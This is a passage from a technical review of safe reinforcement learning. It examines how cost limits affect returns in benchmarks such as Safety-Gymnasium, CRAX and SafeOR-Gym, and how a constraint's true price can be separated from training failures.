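| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 ± 1,972 (283.8 ± 427.6) | 2,940 ± 534 (315.4 ± 190.7) | 3,366 ± 818 (387.0 ± 62.4) |

Under gradient ascent, Hopper's return was 1,682.5 at a limit of 25 and 1,682.9 at 400. The agent with the looser limit broke the speed threshold in 333 more steps per episode and earned nothing for it. Walker2d gained about 9 per cent over the same range and HalfCheetah 7 per cent. (Ant's return went down under the looser limit.)

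With ten seeds per result, these small changes are uncertain. The standard error of Hopper's change is about 46 points, so the data are compatible with either a gain or a loss of around 6 per cent. Walker2d's gain of 272 points is borderline, at about twice its standard error. HalfCheetah's gain of 195 points is smaller than its standard error of 240.

All the gradient-ascent agents in the table met their limits on average, but often narrowly. Hopper's average of 24.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2, suggests that several of the ten runs exceeded 25. PID slightly exceeded the limit of 25 on Hopper and both limits on Walker2d, and the fixed multiplier exceeded 400 on Hopper and Walker2d. Their returns in those cases are probably a little higher than they would be within the limit.

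The effect of the limit also depends on the method. Loosening it from 25 to 400 raised Walker2d's return by 9 per cent under gradient ascent, 31 per cent under PID and 62 per cent with a fixed multiplier. The last figure exaggerates the effect of moving the limit, because the agent's cost was far below the limit at 25 and slightly over it at 400. The runs with a fixed multiplier also varied widely. Walker2d's mean cost of 410 had a standard deviation of 319, so some agents were far more cautious than others trained with the same λ. For HalfCheetah, the standard deviation of the cost is larger than the mean.

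The speed threshold can be used to estimate roughly how much the looser limit should raise returns. Suppose a robot can change speed instantly. It covers one unit of distance per step at the threshold speed, and two at the PPO agent's maximum speed, which it uses in as many steps as the limit allows. Over 1,000 steps, it would cover 975 + 2 × 25 = 1,025 units with a limit of 25, and 600 + 2 × 400 = 1,400 units with a limit of 400, or 37 per cent more. HalfCheetah's reward comes mainly from speed, yet its return rose by only 7 per cent under gradient ascent. Hopper and Walker2d also receive a fixed bonus for each step they stay upright, so their returns should rise by less than 37 per cent, but Hopper's should still rise. Its lack of any gain is therefore more likely due to the training than the task.

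For HalfCheetah, such a small change has little effect on the reported price of safety. Ji and colleagues' PPO agent earned about 7,014 points with this robot. Against that return, the gradient-ascent agent's price of safety is 61 per cent at a limit of 25 and 58 per cent at 400. The baseline comes from a different training setup, so neither percentage is exact, but the gap between them would be small with any baseline of similar size.

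Because individual runs can break a limit that the average meets, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. The stricter limit lowers return more where return rises steeply with the limit. If the PointGoal results lie on a concave curve, training at 20 instead of 25 would lose up to 5.4 points, which is a third of the 16.21 points and nearly a quarter of the return. For Walker2d, training at 380 instead of 400 would lose at most about 15 points out of 3,400, or about 0.4%.

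### Why these multipliers are not prices

In the theory, λ* is the marginal price of safety in units of return. The λ in this study has no such units, because the training code rescales it. PPO improves a policy by following a gradient, which is the direction of change in the network's weights that raises an objective fastest. The length of the gradient gives the rate of improvement. Spoor and colleagues combine the gradients of return and cost with a formula from Stooke and colleagues:

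(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖

The fraction u only keeps the combined step from growing with λ, whereas β changes the trade-off between reward and cost. The factor β rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so the two have equal influence at λ = 1. The penalty for each unit of cost is λβ units of return. If the reward gradient has length 200 and the cost gradient length 4, then β is 50 and a multiplier of 1.11 gives a penalty of 55.5 points per unit of cost. Both lengths change during training, so the penalty changes even when λ is fixed.

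Stooke and colleagues introduced the factor β so that one setting of the controller would work on many tasks. They tested it on PointGoal by multiplying all rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without β, the multiplier had to grow or shrink with the rewards, and training changed greatly. With β, training was nearly the same at all three scales. This is useful for tuning, but the rescaled λ lacks the information needed to measure a price, because multiplying rewards by ten makes each unit of cost worth ten times as many points without changing the rescaled λ.

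The published values of λ* are:

| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 25 | Limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 1.07 | 0.80 | – |
| PointGoal | 4.67 | 2.31 | – |
| PointButton | 7.95 | 4.33 | – |
| PointPush | 2.24 | 0.73 | – |
| Hopper | – | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | – | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant | – | 1.28 | 0.61 |

Within each task, a stricter limit needs a larger multiplier, as expected, but treating the multipliers as marginal prices leads to contradictions. If PointGoal's 2.31 were the marginal price at a limit of 25, concavity would imply that tightening the limit to 10 loses at least 2.31 × 15 = 34.7 points. The gradient-ascent agent lost only 16.21, falling from 22.83 points to 6.62. On PointButton, the frontier is nearly straight, so the marginal price should be almost constant, but λ* nearly doubles when the limit tightens from 25 to 10.

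With exact gradients, the rescaled λ* would be even less informative. At a policy that is optimal under a binding limit, the two parts of the combined gradient cancel, so they must have the same length. With β in the formula, that happens only at λ = 1, whatever the task or limit. Stooke and colleagues say that the rescaling encourages this value. The spread from 0.07 to 7.95 probably arises because PPO estimates the gradients from limited data, and random error adds to their measured lengths. The code also uses a running average of β. The values are still useful as starting points for training with the same code, although Hopper's 0.07 is below the sweep's minimum of 0.1. The slope of the plot of return against cost gives the marginal price.

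### Comparing slopes between tasks

Even in the right units, the slopes of frontiers are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on the scales of return and cost. Multiplying Walker2d's rewards by a hundred would make its frontier a hundred times steeper without changing what the robot can do. Spoor and colleagues observe that the frontiers of the legged robots are generally steeper than those of the Point tasks, and they attribute this to the different scales. They then conclude that the speed limits are more restrictive, but a difference in scale doesn't show how much a limit restricts the agent.

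Tasks with similar raw slopes can lose very different shares of their return. In the gradient-ascent results, tightening the cost limit by one unit reduced return by an average of 16.21/15 = 1.08 points on PointGoal and 272/375 = 0.73 points on Walker2d. As a share of the return at the looser limit, PointGoal lost 4.7 per cent per unit and Walker2d 0.02 per cent, a difference of more than 200 times. By this measure, the limit was far more restrictive for the Point robot over the range tested.

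Expressing reward as a percentage removes its unit, but the result still depends on the reward's zero point, which Walker2d's bonus for staying upright shifts. Percentages also don't make costs comparable across tasks, since a step in a hazard may not be as bad as a step above a speed threshold. Comparisons within one task avoid these problems. If the frontier is five times as steep at a cost of 10 as at a cost of 100, that ratio is the same in any units. A single curve can therefore be divided into steep and flat regions, as far as the curve is accurate.

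Spoor and colleagues add that a steep region is not necessarily hard to learn. The slope measures how much return falls as the limit tightens, and an agent might still find the best policy more easily in a steep region than in a flat one.

### Recommended limits

Their main recommendation is to test algorithms at several limits on each task, with at least one in a steep region and one in a flatter region. One reason is that the best-performing update rule can change with the limit. They suggest these values:

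| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle | 20 and 150 |
| PointGoal | 15 and 40 |
| PointButton | 50 and 150 |
| PointPush | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d | 5 and 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 and 400 |
| Ant | 5 and 400 |

Hopper has three limits, one for each part of its curve. The list does not include the usual benchmark limit of 25. On PointButton, where the frontier has no clear steep or flat region, the two limits mainly spread out the measurements.

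The recommendation to use several limits is well supported, since testing only at a limit of 25 would have missed the 71 per cent drop on PointGoal. The particular values are more tentative, because Spoor and colleagues tested the adaptive updates at only five of the 17 recommended limits (10 on PointPush and 400 on each of the four tasks with legged robots). They chose the values to be informative about algorithms, so a limit of 400 does not show that 400 steps above the speed threshold would be acceptable in a real machine.

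The values also come from curves traced with PPO, and another algorithm's curve may bend elsewhere. In a small check on PointCircle, Spoor and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), which keeps learning from stored past experience, whereas PPO uses only recent data. They used 15 multipliers and five seeds. The SAC frontier had a different shape, and PPO achieved the better trade-off between return and cost. Because the task was the same, so was the best attainable return at each cost, and SAC's lower returns must come from its training. PPO's curve may also lie below the true frontier, but this comparison can't show by how much.

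## Limits that are too tight, too loose or the same for every task

Spoor and colleagues recommend a separate limit for each task, but many benchmarks follow Safety Gym and use one limit for every task. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested the same limit on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their paper is mainly about learning a safety constraint from comparisons between recorded episodes, but for reference they also trained PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. Three of the tasks limit the speed of legged robots, and the other three are the Point robot's Goal, Push and Button tasks.

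### One limit for six tasks

In the main experiment each task had its own cost limit, and in a second experiment the limit was 20 everywhere. These are PPO-Lagrangian's average returns, with average costs in brackets:

| Task | Own limit | Return at own limit | Return at limit 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 (4.8) | 2,803 (20.8) | +7% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 (4.9) | 3,075 (19.5) | +1% |
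| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 (5.0) | 6,248 (19.7) | +6% |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 (20.7) | 23.50 (20.7) | none |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 (36.2) | 1.81 (19.8) | −62% |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 (38.3) | 2.62 (18.5) | −71% |

Lowering the cost limit from 40 to 20 on Button reduced the return by 71 per cent, while lowering it from 20 to 5 on HalfCheetah reduced the return by about 7 per cent. For each unit of reduction in achieved cost, Button lost 3.6 per cent of the return it had earned at the looser limit, and HalfCheetah lost 0.4 per cent.

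The tasks explain much of the difference. On Button, the robot has to cross a floor with hazards and moving obstacles to earn anything, so a strict limit restricts nearly every trip. For a running robot, the rough distance estimate used for Spoor and colleagues' tasks implies that 15 more fast steps in 1,000 add only about 1.5 per cent to the distance covered.

Li, Ruan and Geng argue that a uniform limit is often uninformative, because a loose one is vacuous on simple tasks and a tight one is infeasible on complex tasks. Their results support a weaker claim. When the limit on HalfCheetah rose from 5 to 20, the agent's cost rose to 20 too, so the limit was still binding. The price of safety would be about 63 per cent at a limit of 5 and 60 per cent at 20, measured against the 7,014 points that Ji and colleagues' PPO agent scored in a different training setup. Changing the limit within that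 range made little difference, but the limit was far from vacuous. On Button, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit of 20 with a positive return, and another algorithm in the comparison got its cost down to 3.4, so the limit was feasible.

They also write that at the common limit, returns on Push and Button fell to near zero, which made the algorithms indistinguishable. That is somewhat overstated, since the four algorithms' returns on Button ranged from −2.73 to 2.62. The figures for the common limit have no standard deviations, so the smaller differences are hard to judge, but the drops on Push and Button are much larger than the spread between seeds at the original limits (0.67 and 1.06 points).

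They solve this by raising the limit on harder tasks, from 20 on Goal to 35 on Push and 40 on Button. This is reasonable in a benchmark that has to separate good algorithms from bad ones. It is odd as a safety requirement, because the robot is allowed twice as many unsafe contacts on Button as on Goal only because Button is harder. The looser limits also allow higher returns, which makes the price of safety look lower on hard tasks.

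### A limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to any positive cost limit where a single violation would be catastrophic, as when a robot works close to people. They argue that a limit such as 25 mixes the problem statement with a setting that researchers tune. A limit of zero needs no tuning, and it constrains individual episodes as well as the average. Since costs can't be negative, their average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost.

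It does make training harder. With d = 0, the basic Lagrangian update becomes

λ ← λ + ηJ_C(π)

and λ can only rise, as Wagner and colleagues point out. Nothing brings it down again once the agent has become safe. Early accidents can leave a penalty so high that the agent stops trying to earn reward. The theory is weaker at zero too. No policy can have a cost strictly below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the usual proof of a zero duality gap no longer applies.

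Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, ran into this problem with a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen to a given orientation. Dropping the pen counts as a failure with a cost of 1. The hand can't pick the pen up again, so the cost of an episode is at most 1, and the average cost is the fraction of episodes in which it drops the pen. They trained CPO at several limits. As the limit fell, the hand dropped the pen less often but also did less of the task. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about turning the pen and settled on not moving. At a limit of zero, the hand also learned nothing, as did three simulated robots that had to run without falling.

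They therefore used a limit of 0.1 for these tasks, which allows the hand to drop the pen in one episode out of ten. Safety Gym's limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 allows the robot to touch hazards briefly in every episode and carry on. Although 0.1 is a much smaller number, which limit is stricter depends on how bad a dropped pen is compared with a step in a hazard.

Very low limits are also hard to check. If an agent has no failures in 50 evaluation episodes, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Confirming a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 episodes without a failure, and no number of episodes can confirm a rate of exactly zero.

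### Infeasible or hard to learn

When an agent earns nothing at a strict limit, there may be no better policy that meets the limit, or the agent may have failed to find one. There may also be no policy that meets the limit, which leaves the price of safety undefined. Final returns alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

A limit of 0.01 was probably feasible, since a motionless hand should rarely drop the pen. It is less clear whether a hand could also turn the pen at that failure rate. Mani and colleagues think learning was the obstacle. In their view, penalties from early failures discourage exploration, so the agent gathers data from only a small part of the environment and never discovers that other behaviour is safe.

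A grid world illustrates this. An agent has to cross an island without stepping into water. Safe routes to the goal exist, but a standard agent learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near the start and seldom reached the goal. An agent that also received its distance from the nearest water learned to reach the goal. This experiment used a fixed penalty for failure, so it is indirect evidence about cost limits. The hand task provides more direct evidence. At a limit of 0.1, CPO's final return was 4,154. When the agent also received a learned forecast of how soon a failure might occur, its return rose to 7,176, and it dropped the pen less often during training. Because the task and the limit were the same, much of the first agent's lost return was probably avoidable.

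Wagner and colleagues construct a case in which a good policy exists but CPO can't reach it. The agent can enter a second state, where one action is safe and another has a cost. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action, so its cost is zero. An untrained agent sometimes takes the costly action, which makes entering look dangerous. While the agent exceeds the cost limit, CPO reduces cost as fast as it can, and it never raises the probability of entering. If the agent enters half the time at first, its return can never exceed half that of the best policy.

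They also trained ten existing algorithms at a limit of zero on Safety-Gymnasium. On Hopper's speed-limit task, CPO had an average cost of 0.0 and a return of 880, so an agent can evidently meet this limit and still behave usefully. On the harder version of PointGoal, all ten exceeded the limit, with average costs from 8.7 to 110. Four of them also had returns between −1.5 and −2.5. The obstacles in this task don't move on their own, so a robot that starts clear of them and stands still has a cost of zero and a return of about zero. The limit can't explain why these four agents had higher costs and lower returns than a robot that stands still.

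A multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign of an infeasible limit, but not at a limit of zero, where it grows after every violation even when safe policies exist. A better test is to look for a single policy that meets the limit, by training on cost alone or by writing a simple rule such as standing still. Finding one proves that the limit is feasible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is infeasible.

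When the same ten algorithms were trained with a limit of 15 instead of 0, they became much less safe on the speed-limit tasks and on a task in which a car drives in circles, without getting much higher returns. This agrees with the nearly flat results for HalfCheetah and Walker2d above. On harder tasks, returns rose modestly. Many of the agents trained with a limit of 0 had never come close to zero cost, so raising the limit to 15 may have changed their achieved cost by much less than 15. That could explain why returns didn't rise more, since a concave frontier should be steepest near zero.

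In *OmniPiano* (2026), four simulated robot hands play a piece on the piano while the total power used by their motors must stay under a limit. The limits were 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. Two constrained algorithms, CPO and CUP, trained for five million steps at each limit, with three seeds. At the strictest limit, both still used too much power at the end of training. That limit could be infeasible, or five million steps could be too few. CPO earned less reward and hit the right keys less accurately at the two stricter limits, as expected. CUP played least accurately at the loosest limit. The best attainable return can't fall when the limit is loosened, so this result must come from training or from noise between seeds.

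Some strict limits barely reduce reward. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025), a study of cars joining a motorway, varied the limit from 0.1 down to 0.001, and average reward changed only slightly. The best reward and the lowest cost both came at 0.01. Looser limits could make training unstable, and stricter ones slowed it down. Changing the limit a hundredfold therefore affected return less in this task than changing it twofold did on Button.

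*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* concludes that designers can tune the limit for safety without affecting reward, which would be bad advice for the Point robot.

### Moving the limit in both directions

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on their CRAX tasks at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Return fell on every task as the limit tightened. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return by substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

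On a concave frontier, tightening the limit loses at least as much return as loosening it by the same amount gains. In the three-route example, the best attainable return is 50 at a limit of 15, 70 at 25 and about 81 at 35, so tightening from 25 by ten units loses 20 points and loosening by ten gains about 11. Scaling a price measured only at 25 proportionally is therefore not a sound way to estimate the price at 15, and the estimate would usually be too low.

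Some of the measured losses must have another cause, though. On the easiest version of Humanoid Height, in which a humanoid walks under a low ceiling, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 6.4 at a limit of 25, so the same policy would also have met a limit of 15. If the agent's return fell when the limit was tightened to 15, the stricter limit made training worse even though it still allowed the original policy.

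### Averages over a suite

The standard limit in CRAX is 25 for all eight tasks, but it is much stricter on some than on others. An unconstrained PPO agent had a cost of 1,153 on Humanoid Velocity and 45 on Point Circle, so meeting the limit means cutting cost by 98 per cent on the first and 44 per cent on the second. Episodes also range from 200 to 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 25 allows 12.5 per cent of steps to be unsafe in the shortest episodes and 1.25 per cent in the longest.

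The published returns on the easiest level give the following prices for PPO-Lagrangian, measured against PPO:

| Task | PPO's cost | Price at a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Pathway | 15.0 | −9% |
| Humanoid Height | 20.2 | 47% |
| Point Circle | 45.0 | 29% |
| Spider Lift | 59.5 | 8% |
| Reacher Reach | 84.8 | 51% |
| Point Goal | 100.4 | 6% |
| Point Push | 227.7 | 59% |
| Humanoid Velocity | 1,153.0 | 55% |

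On Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, PPO met the limit although it does not optimise for cost, and Tomilin and colleagues describe the limit on these tasks as not binding. If that is right, the lowest possible price on both tasks is zero, and the measured price of 47 per cent on Humanoid Height is due entirely to a failure of training. Replacing the two measured prices with zero lowers the suite's average from 31 to 26 per cent, while leaving the two tasks out raises it to 35 per cent.

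Whether a limit looks slack depends on which unconstrained agent is used to judge it. On Humanoid Height, unconstrained PPO earned a return of 5,230 within the cost limit of 25, but unconstrained SAC exceeded the limit. If the best possible policy also exceeds it, the limit does bind, and the lowest possible price of safety is above zero. PPO-Lagrangian still did badly, because its return was only 2,793, far below what PPO earned within the same limit.

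The choice of tasks can change the average far more than this. With the same algorithm and limit, a suite of Walker Pathway, Point Goal, Spider Lift and Point Circle would have an average price of 9 per cent, while the other four tasks would average 53 per cent. For perfectly trained agents, tasks with slack limits have a price of zero, so adding them lowers the average. Adding two such tasks to six with an average price of 40 per cent would lower the average to 30 per cent, although the price on each of the six would be unchanged.

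Changing the difficulty level has a similar effect. On the hardest level of the same eight tasks, the limit is still 25, but PPO exceeds it on every task, and PPO-Lagrangian's average price rises from 31 to 76 per cent. That average includes a price of 100 per cent on Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four feet off the ground. The five algorithms that met the limit there had returns of 0.1 or less and costs between 1.1 and 1.6. Because they left most of the permitted cost unused, their returns can't be used to estimate what a well-trained robot could earn at a cost of 25.

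An infeasible limit would also distort the average. The price on that task is undefined, but the formula still turns the trained agent's return into a percentage. That percentage depends on how the algorithm behaves when it can't meet the limit. An agent that stands still might contribute a price of 100 per cent to the average, while one that ignores the limit might contribute a price near zero.

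Setting a separate limit for each task avoids some of these problems, but the average then depends on the limits chosen. In the experiments by Li, Ruan and Geng, replacing the individual limits with a common limit of 20 raised returns on the three speed-limit tasks by an average of 5 per cent and lowered them on the three Point tasks by an average of 44 per cent. Whether a common limit seems generous or severe therefore depends on which tasks are in the suite.

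## Separating the constraint's price from the algorithm's failures

The measured price of safety compares two trained agents, and either may earn less than the best policy available to it. The baseline's shortfall is S_0 and the constrained agent's is S_d:

S_0 = V(∞) − J_R(π_0)

S_d = V(d) − J_R(π_d)

Rearranging these and subtracting gives

J_R(π_0) − J_R(π_d) = [V(∞) − V(d)] + S_d − S_0

The left-hand side is the measured price, and the bracket is the lowest possible price. Poor training of the constrained agent raises the measured price, and poor training of the baseline lowers it.

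In the three-route example with a limit of 25, V(∞) is 100 and V(25) is 70, so the lowest possible price is 30 points. Trained agents could produce almost any other figure:

| Baseline return | Constrained return | S_0 | S_d | Measured price | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| 95 | 45 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 53% |
| 80 | 65 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 19% |
| 60 | 66 | 40 | 4 | −6 | −10% |
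| 80 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 38% |

In the last row, the two shortfalls are equal and cancel, so the price in points is correct. The percentage is still too high because the weak baseline's return is also the denominator. The percentage is correct only when both agents fall short of their best returns by the same fraction, as with returns of 80 and 56.

The constrained agent can fall short by leaving part of its allowance unused or by earning too little at the cost it does incur. If its achieved cost is c, then

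S_d = [V(d) − V(c)] + [V(c) − J_R(π_d)]

Suppose the agent in the second row of the table has a cost of 15. The best attainable return at that cost is 50, so 20 of its 25 missing points come from unused allowance and 5 from poor driving. If an agent exceeds the limit, the first bracket is negative, and the extra return can hide poor training. An agent with a cost of 35 and a return of 75 is about 6 points below the best attainable return at that cost, even though its return is higher than the optimum of 70.

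### Shortfalls that change with the limit

A sweep normally uses one baseline for every limit, so S_0 cancels when a reader compares the prices at two limits. But the constrained agent's shortfall can change from one limit to the next, and this change is easy to mistake for an effect of the limit.

The Ant robot is the clearest case in the eight-task study by Spoor and colleagues. Under gradient ascent, it earned 3,387 points with a cost limit of 25 but only 2,727 with a limit of 400. The policy trained at 25 had a cost of 27.75, slightly over its own limit but far below 400, so it would have satisfied the looser limit. The best attainable return at 400 is therefore at least 3,387, and the agent trained at that limit fell at least 660 points short of it. Whatever the baseline, the measured price of safety would be 660 points higher at the looser limit, even though the lowest possible price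 can only fall or stay the same as the limit loosens.

The standard deviation in return over ten runs grew from 23 points at the limit of 25 to 1,055 at 400, which suggests that some runs went badly wrong. The 660-point drop in return is about twice its standard error, so chance could account for some of it, but PID updates show the same pattern, with a return of 3,332 at the strict limit and 2,204 at the loose one. A fixed multiplier did worst at the strict limit, where it averaged −2,602 points at a cost of 0.52. PID updates met the same limit with nearly 6,000 more points, so that much of the fixed-multiplier agent's loss was avoidable.

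The pattern can also differ between algorithms on the same task. *OmniPiano* tested piano-playing hands at cost limits from 0.3 to 10 times the benchmark's usual limit for the piece. CPO did better at the looser limits, but CUP did not consistently improve. CPO's improvement is in the direction the frontier predicts, but the results don't show how much of it came from the frontier and how much from easier training. Both algorithms exceeded the strictest limit, so their returns there include some reward that a compliant agent might have had to give up.

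Playing accuracy is useful because it has a known maximum. The benchmark measures it by F1, which combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that the hands pressed. A perfect performance scores 1. In a separate test without a safety limit, F1 on the same piece was only 0.45. Even if robot hands can't reach 1, an unconstrained baseline at that level probably falls well short of what they can achieve.

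On tasks that restricted how far the finger joints could bend, CPO and CRPO reduced cost without losing reward or accuracy relative to PPO, so the measured price was about zero or less. By the formula, PPO's shortfall must then have exceeded the constrained agent's by at least the lowest possible price, which could be zero or quite large.

### How much an unused allowance matters

On PointCircle, with a cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues' fixed-multiplier agent had a cost of 4.75 and a return of 45.16. The PID agent had a cost of 23.37 and a return of 46.10. If the PID agent was close to the frontier, the fixed-multiplier agent lost about 2 per cent of its possible return by using less than a fifth of the allowed cost.

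The gradient-ascent agent on this task had a cost of 19.94 and a reward of only 41.80. It took about 15 more unsafe steps per episode than the cautious agent and earned less reward, so its lost reward came mainly from poor training at that cost. These results also don't fit well with the smoothed frontier, which rises steeply up to a cost of about 20. Judging by the retrained agents, most of the rise happens at costs below 5.

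In PointButton, by contrast, the fixed-multiplier agent earned 3.79 points at a cost of 14.11 under the same limit, while the PID agent earned 5.41 at a cost of 24.85. The fixed-multiplier agent used more than half of its allowance and still earned 30 per cent less. The reward lost by leaving some of the allowance unused depends on the slope of the frontier between the achieved cost and the limit, so the achieved cost alone is a poor guide to the size of the loss.

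### Testing a curve for concavity

Without knowing the optimum, a reader can still detect some training failures from the shape of a measured curve. An optimal frontier cannot get steeper as the limit loosens, because a random choice between two policies would fill any dent. To apply the test, take three agents with costs a < b < c and returns R_a, R_b and R_c, and let

w = (b − a)/(c − a)

Using the agent at c in a fraction w of episodes and the agent at a in the rest gives an average cost of b and an average return of (1 − w)R_a + wR_c. If R_b is lower than this return, the agent at b is not optimal.

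Hopper's measured curve fails the test because it steepens again above a cost of 300. The true frontier can't do this when the robot may randomise, so noise, smoothing or suboptimal training must have contributed to the second steep part, though Spoor and colleagues interpret it as a region where the constraint becomes restrictive again.

The retrained agents give a rough estimate of how far the PID agent's return falls below that of a mixture of agents with the same cost. One Hopper agent earned 1,683 points at a cost of 24.5, and another earned 1,980 at a cost of 428.9. A mixture that used the second agent in 80 per cent of episodes would have a cost of 347.5 and earn about 1,920 points. The PID agent, which had the same cost, earned 1,713, about 206 fewer. But the standard error of this gap is about 165 points, even before allowing for uncertainty in the costs, so noise alone could explain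 it.

The evidence is stronger for Ant. A mixture of the PID agent trained with a limit of 25 (3,332 points at a cost of 18.6) and the fixed-multiplier agent trained with a limit of 400 (4,023 points at a cost of 506) would earn about 3,760 points at a cost of 323. The gradient-ascent agent earned 2,727 points at that same cost. The gap of about 1,040 points is 2.7 times its standard error, again treating the costs as exact. Using the full allowance of 400 would earn the mixture another 110 points. The gradient-ascent agent therefore fell short by at least about 1,150 points, nearly all because it earned too little for the cost it incurred.

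For a sweep of fixed penalty weights, the test works even if the agent is not allowed to randomise. Each agent is meant to maximise return minus λ times cost, where λ is its penalty weight. If one agent lies below the line between two others, at least one of those two scores higher at any λ, so the agent below the line failed to maximise its own objective. This applies only loosely to Spoor and colleagues' sweep, because their rescaling lets the effective penalty change during training.

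A curve can pass the test and still be badly wrong. Suppose that a researcher tunes an algorithm for the three-route task at a limit of 25 and then runs it with the same settings at 10 and 65:

| Limit | Best attainable return | Shortfall | Measured return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| 25 | 70 | 2 | 68 |
| 10 | 40 | 15 | 25 |

The measured returns form a concave curve. Tightening the limit from 65 to 25 lowers the measured return by only 7 points, although the frontier falls by 20. Tightening it from 25 to 10 lowers the measured return by 43 points, while the frontier falls by 30. The curve makes the limit look almost harmless down to 25 and very harmful below it, partly because the researcher tuned the algorithm at 25.

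Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) give some evidence in *e-COP* that settings do not always transfer between cost limits. Their algorithm, also called e-COP, is designed for episodes of fixed length. Its penalty begins to act before the predicted cost reaches the limit, which is meant to prevent abrupt changes in behaviour at the boundary. They took the settings of an e-COP agent trained at one limit and reused them at other limits in the same environment. They report that e-COP adapted well, while the competing algorithms might need further tuning for each limit. They were testing their own algorithm, however, and the comparison doesn't establish that anyone had tuned the competitors carefully at the original limit. Agnihotri (2025) includes the same test in a dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, and adds that the swings in cost under Lagrangian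 methods were not tied to one particular limit. Retuning might therefore not remove them.

### Computing the optimum

More training runs can't determine the lowest possible price, which is the difference between V(∞) and V(d). A trained baseline's return is only a lower bound on V(∞), and the return of a trained agent within the limit is only a lower bound on V(d). Two lower bounds don't bound the difference, so at least one of the two optima has to be found by a method other than training.

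Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to find constrained optima. Their nine environments are industrial planning problems, such as ordering stock or scheduling power stations. Most are deterministic, so Gurobi can compute in advance the best plan that satisfies every constraint. The team then trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on the same problems with a cost limit of 25.

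In the inventory task, an agent orders goods for a chain of suppliers, producers, distributors and a shop over 30 days. In the power task, it decides which of five generators to run in each hour of a day, and its return is minus the operating cost. All the agents in this table had an average cost of zero:

| Task | Solver's optimum | Algorithm | Return | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 11,266 | CRPO | 7,599 | 3,667 (33%) |
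| Inventory | 11,266 | SAC-Lagrangian | −14,387 | 25,653 (228%) |
| Power | −197,258 | FOCOPS | −220,312 | 23,054 (12%) |
| Power | −197,258 | P3O | −556,101 | 358,843 (182%) |

CRPO's agent was the best of the eight on the inventory task, but it still missed a third of the return available without any violation. If a paper compared these agents with a common baseline, P3O's price of safety on the power task would be about 336,000 points higher than FOCOPS's, even though the constraints, limit and achieved cost were the same.

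The solver had to avoid all violations, whereas the agents were allowed a cost of 25. The best attainable return under the agents' limit is therefore at least as high as the solver's optimum, so the agents fall short of it by at least the amounts in the table.

A simple rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level did much better on the inventory task. It earned 10,949 points, within 3 per cent of the optimum. If the rule also respects the constraints, its score shows without a solver that the trained agents' losses were mostly avoidable. Such rules are worth trying wherever a solver is unavailable, although they are harder to write for tasks with complicated constraints.

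The solver also helps distinguish an infeasible limit from one that is hard to learn. On two factory-scheduling tasks, all eight algorithms ended with costs between 71 and 84, above the limit of 25. Since the solver finds schedules that satisfy every constraint, the limit is feasible and the algorithms failed to learn to meet it.

To get the lowest possible price as well as the shortfall, a researcher needs V(∞) and could get it by running the solver again without the safety constraints. For one of the tasks, V(∞) is clear without running the solver. In that task, an agent schedules production and maintenance for three compressors, and its reward is the negative of what it spends on electricity and on product bought from outside. Failing to supply customers adds to the safety cost but doesn't reduce the reward. Without a limit on the safety cost, the best plan is to make and buy nothing,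 so V(∞) is zero as long as the electricity price is never negative.

TRPO-Lagrangian was the only algorithm to meet the limit on this task, with a cost of 19.85 and a return of −1,273. Measured against the ideal baseline of zero, its price of safety is 1,273 points, which can't be expressed as a percentage because the baseline is zero. Ramanujam and colleagues class the task as one where at least one algorithm met the limit and came within 35 per cent of the solver's return. That algorithm must be TRPO-Lagrangian, so the solver's return is at best −1,273/1.35, or about −943. If the small permitted cost makes little difference to the optimum, the constraints account for at least 943 points of the price and training for at most 330, about a quarter.

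This approach works only on problems that a solver can handle, which excludes most simulated robots. Randomness is also an obstacle. In a version of the compressor task with random breakdowns, the solver received the breakdowns in advance. No real agent has that information, so the solver's return is an upper bound on the best attainable return, and the gap between it and the trained agent's return may overstate how far training fell short.

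### When the algorithm solves a stricter problem

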